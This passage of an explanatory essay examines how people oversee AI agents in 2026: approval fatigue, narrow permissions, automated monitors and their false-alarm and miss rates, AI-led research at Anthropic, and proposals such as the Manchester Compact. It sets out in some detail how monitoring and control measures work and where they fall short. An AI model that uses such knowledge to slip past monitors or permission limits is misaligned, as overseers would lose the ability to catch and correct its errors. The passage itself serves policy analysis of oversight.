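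In early 2026 Anthropic and the US government clashed over who sets such limits. Anthropic wanted its military contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

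Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without people. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out. An elected government has a better claim than a supplier to set military purposes. But ordering a model to do something it can't do reliably doesn't give a commander more control over the result.

Years of talks at the United Nations have not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that called for more discussion. An expert group in Geneva was supposed to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a rule that nearly every other state accepts.

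### Volume

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company's monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Spending five seconds on each decision would have required nearly 10,000 full-time human reviewers.

The average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, according to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). De Zoete and Burnikell are directors of the institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI for the British government. In an eight-hour day, a researcher who only checked the agents' work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

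Many agents ask their users for permission before they act, and users who get too many requests stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not show that users were careless.

Many users eventually stop approving each step. In February, Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

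Passing the work to senior staff can overload them. The Straits Times mentions that Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Senior engineers know more, but there are fewer of them, and AI agents don't slow down when the review queue gets long. The same article cites an eight-month study of a US technology company, where generative AI raised productivity but also led to fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions.

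### Fewer approvals and narrower permissions

Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, tries to save people's attention for the most important steps. According to an opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, people approve only critical and irreversible steps, technical limits restrict what each agent can do, and "watchdog" agents raise an alert when something looks wrong.

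In the benefits office, an agent could read letters, look up tax records and draft replies on its own, but it would need a caseworker's approval to refuse or close a claim. If 3,000 actions a month needed approval, caseworkers would review fewer than one in a hundred of the agent's actions, and eight caseworkers could spend twenty minutes on each review.

Somebody has to decide beforehand which steps are critical, and this is difficult. If an agent wrongly corrects one income record, the change is easy to reverse. If it makes the same mistake in 500 records, it may lower rent payments across a district before anyone notices. A caseworker who approves the last of 40 steps also depends on the other 39. If the agent misread the dismissal letter at step three, the approval screen may show a neat summary that wrongly lists the claimant as employed.

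Narrow permissions limit an AI agent even when nobody is watching it. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which governs the data a system can read, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. The software enforces action control when the agent tries to act. An agent whose job is to list overpayments can have permission to read payment records but no means of sending a debt notice, even if it concludes that it should send one. A limit of 50 closures a day would have stopped the faulty agents after two and a half minutes.

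Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful. An agent that can't email an employer can't find out whether a job ended, so staff will ask for wider permissions, and each request may be sensible by itself. Permissions also don't prevent an agent from making bad decisions within its limits. An agent allowed to close 50 claims a day can close 50 that should have stayed open.

### Software that watches the agents

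At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every agent action before it happens, usually within seconds. In August, it blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. A separate system looks at what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People review about 50 of the most serious cases each week.

This is selective review on a very large scale. Like an override rate, the share of actions blocked doesn't show how many the monitor should have blocked. People might review only 50 cases a week because no others deserve their attention, or because the company doesn't have enough staff to read more.

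False alarms limit how much monitors can help. Suppose 100 of the benefits agents' 400,000 monthly actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them. If it also flags one in every thousand harmless actions, caseworkers get about 490 alerts, of which 18% are real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes 41 hours. A second monitor that catches the same 90 but flags one in every hundred harmless actions would produce about 4,090 alerts, of which only 2% are real, and reviewing them would take 341 hours. That workload would bring back the fatigue the monitor was meant to relieve.

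The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions in time to trigger automatic safeguards or human review. But many of the techniques are new, researchers understand their limits poorly, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. AI monitors also make mistakes. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review transcripts containing known safety violations, the model missed the violations in 19% of the transcripts. An office therefore needs to test its monitor with planted errors, as it would test its caseworkers.

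### Knowledge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A reviewer who can check a 27-hour task only by redoing it needs more than three working days, and has to expect about half of the models' attempts at such tasks to be wrong.

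These tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, and agents do worse in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data like these to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can handle in practice, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. The two sets of tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a gap between 27 hours and about three is hard to explain by measurement alone.

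A lower success rate doesn't make oversight easier. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that agents' work can look finished and still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Reviewers therefore have to work out which tasks the agents completed correctly.

People still do better than models at some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers can train models by trial and error more easily on problems that a computer can mark, such as coding and maths, than on choosing a research direction.

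Models have improved most where their answers are easiest to check, which is mildly good news for oversight. The danger is in work that a model does well enough to convince a reviewer but that nobody can easily check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how much a good method of checking can help people oversee AI. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. At ten seconds a line, a person would need over 25 years of full-time work to read the original, but only five or six weeks to read the short version.

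People can know that the proof is valid without reading either version, as long as they check that the theorem at the top really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the definitions are right, and that the checking program works. A mathematician can do this without being able to find the proof, so the machine's greater ability is no longer an obstacle. People still need to read the proof to understand *why* the hypothesis is true.

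The benefits office could use the same method for part of its work. It could write the rule on income and rent in a formal language and have an AI prove that its payment software follows the rule for every possible claim. But no proof can establish that a dismissal letter is genuine or that a claimant's hardship is severe. And if the written rule uses last year's income, software proven to follow it will still reject the claim of the man who lost his job in March.

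### When AI does the research that builds AI

Speed, volume and knowledge all matter when companies use AI to develop AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. This is one level below full autonomy on the company's scale, and Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area measured. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work.

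Anthropic produced these figures from its own records, such as Slack messages. Four METR researchers got a closer look than most outsiders do, spending 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they attributed most of the acceleration to AI but found that human researchers remained in control.

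Readers can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it considered the material proprietary. The company has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but it decides what access to give, whereas bank examiners don't depend on the bank's permission in this way.

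A mistake in AI research can also outlast the project it came from. De Zoete and Burnikell warn that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. Mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models, including the ones that do the next round of checking.

### The AI Security Institute's letter and the Manchester Compact

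De Zoete and Burnikell sent their letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day. They wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence shows current safety methods will work for much more capable systems. They believe AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain".

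They also gave reasons why this might not happen. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, and so could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' internal estimates.

Burnham responded by proposing the Manchester Compact, an agreement that he wants the G20 group of large economies to sign when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. It has four guardrails:

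- *Control.* AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- *Transparency.* Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- *Independent checks.* Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
- *AI for good.* AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The control guardrail requires something that Burnham's own advisers say nobody can yet guarantee. The guardrails on transparency and independent checks are more practical, because governments could require them now. They would also address the problem with the METR report, since a company could no longer decide alone what outsiders may see. The last guardrail, on purposes, is the vaguest, because most governments could agree that AI should be a force for good without agreeing on anything it should do.

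The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The standards would be voluntary for companies and would cover the monitoring of advanced models, automated research and risk management. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world can't wait for the 2027 summit.

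The biggest obstacle to a compact is the United States, home of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British one gets. A compact without the US could still improve testing elsewhere, but it would leave out the companies that most worried Burnham.

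### Slow down, or move oversight elsewhere?

One view is that people should slow or forbid AI that they can't oversee. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the US government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily. He also wants Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI defend their company's proposed limits on superintelligence. They think even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding.

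The Digi.no article takes the other view, that oversight can move from individual actions to goals, limits and results. People would set the criteria, boundaries and rules for stopping, and software would hand control back to them when risk passes a threshold. Societies already oversee experts this way. Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, but a hospital can require a licence, restrict which operations the surgeon performs and count how many patients recover.

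That comparison is fair as long as results come quickly, can be measured, and are tolerable when they are bad. A hospital can learn from its first few failed operations. The benefits office can let agents approve claims within fixed limits, but it should be slower to let them refuse claims, because someone wrongly refused may be evicted before an audit finds the mistake. Oversight by results also fails if the office measures a poor proxy, such as overpayments alone.

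Supporters of slowing down have the better argument where one failure could be catastrophic or where mistakes pass into later systems. People can't learn by trial and error if the first error is irreversible. AI research carries some of both risks, so it is reasonable to ask for stricter limits there than in a benefits office, even though researchers at both companies still direct the work.

Delay has drawbacks too. A six-week delay to a model that would help find new medicines means that some patients get them six weeks later, and a company that pauses alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks, and by 46% to 77% in the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. A company's staff may be better able to oversee the next model if they use a pause to test its monitors and narrow its agents' permissions,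 but not if they merely wait while competitors carry on.
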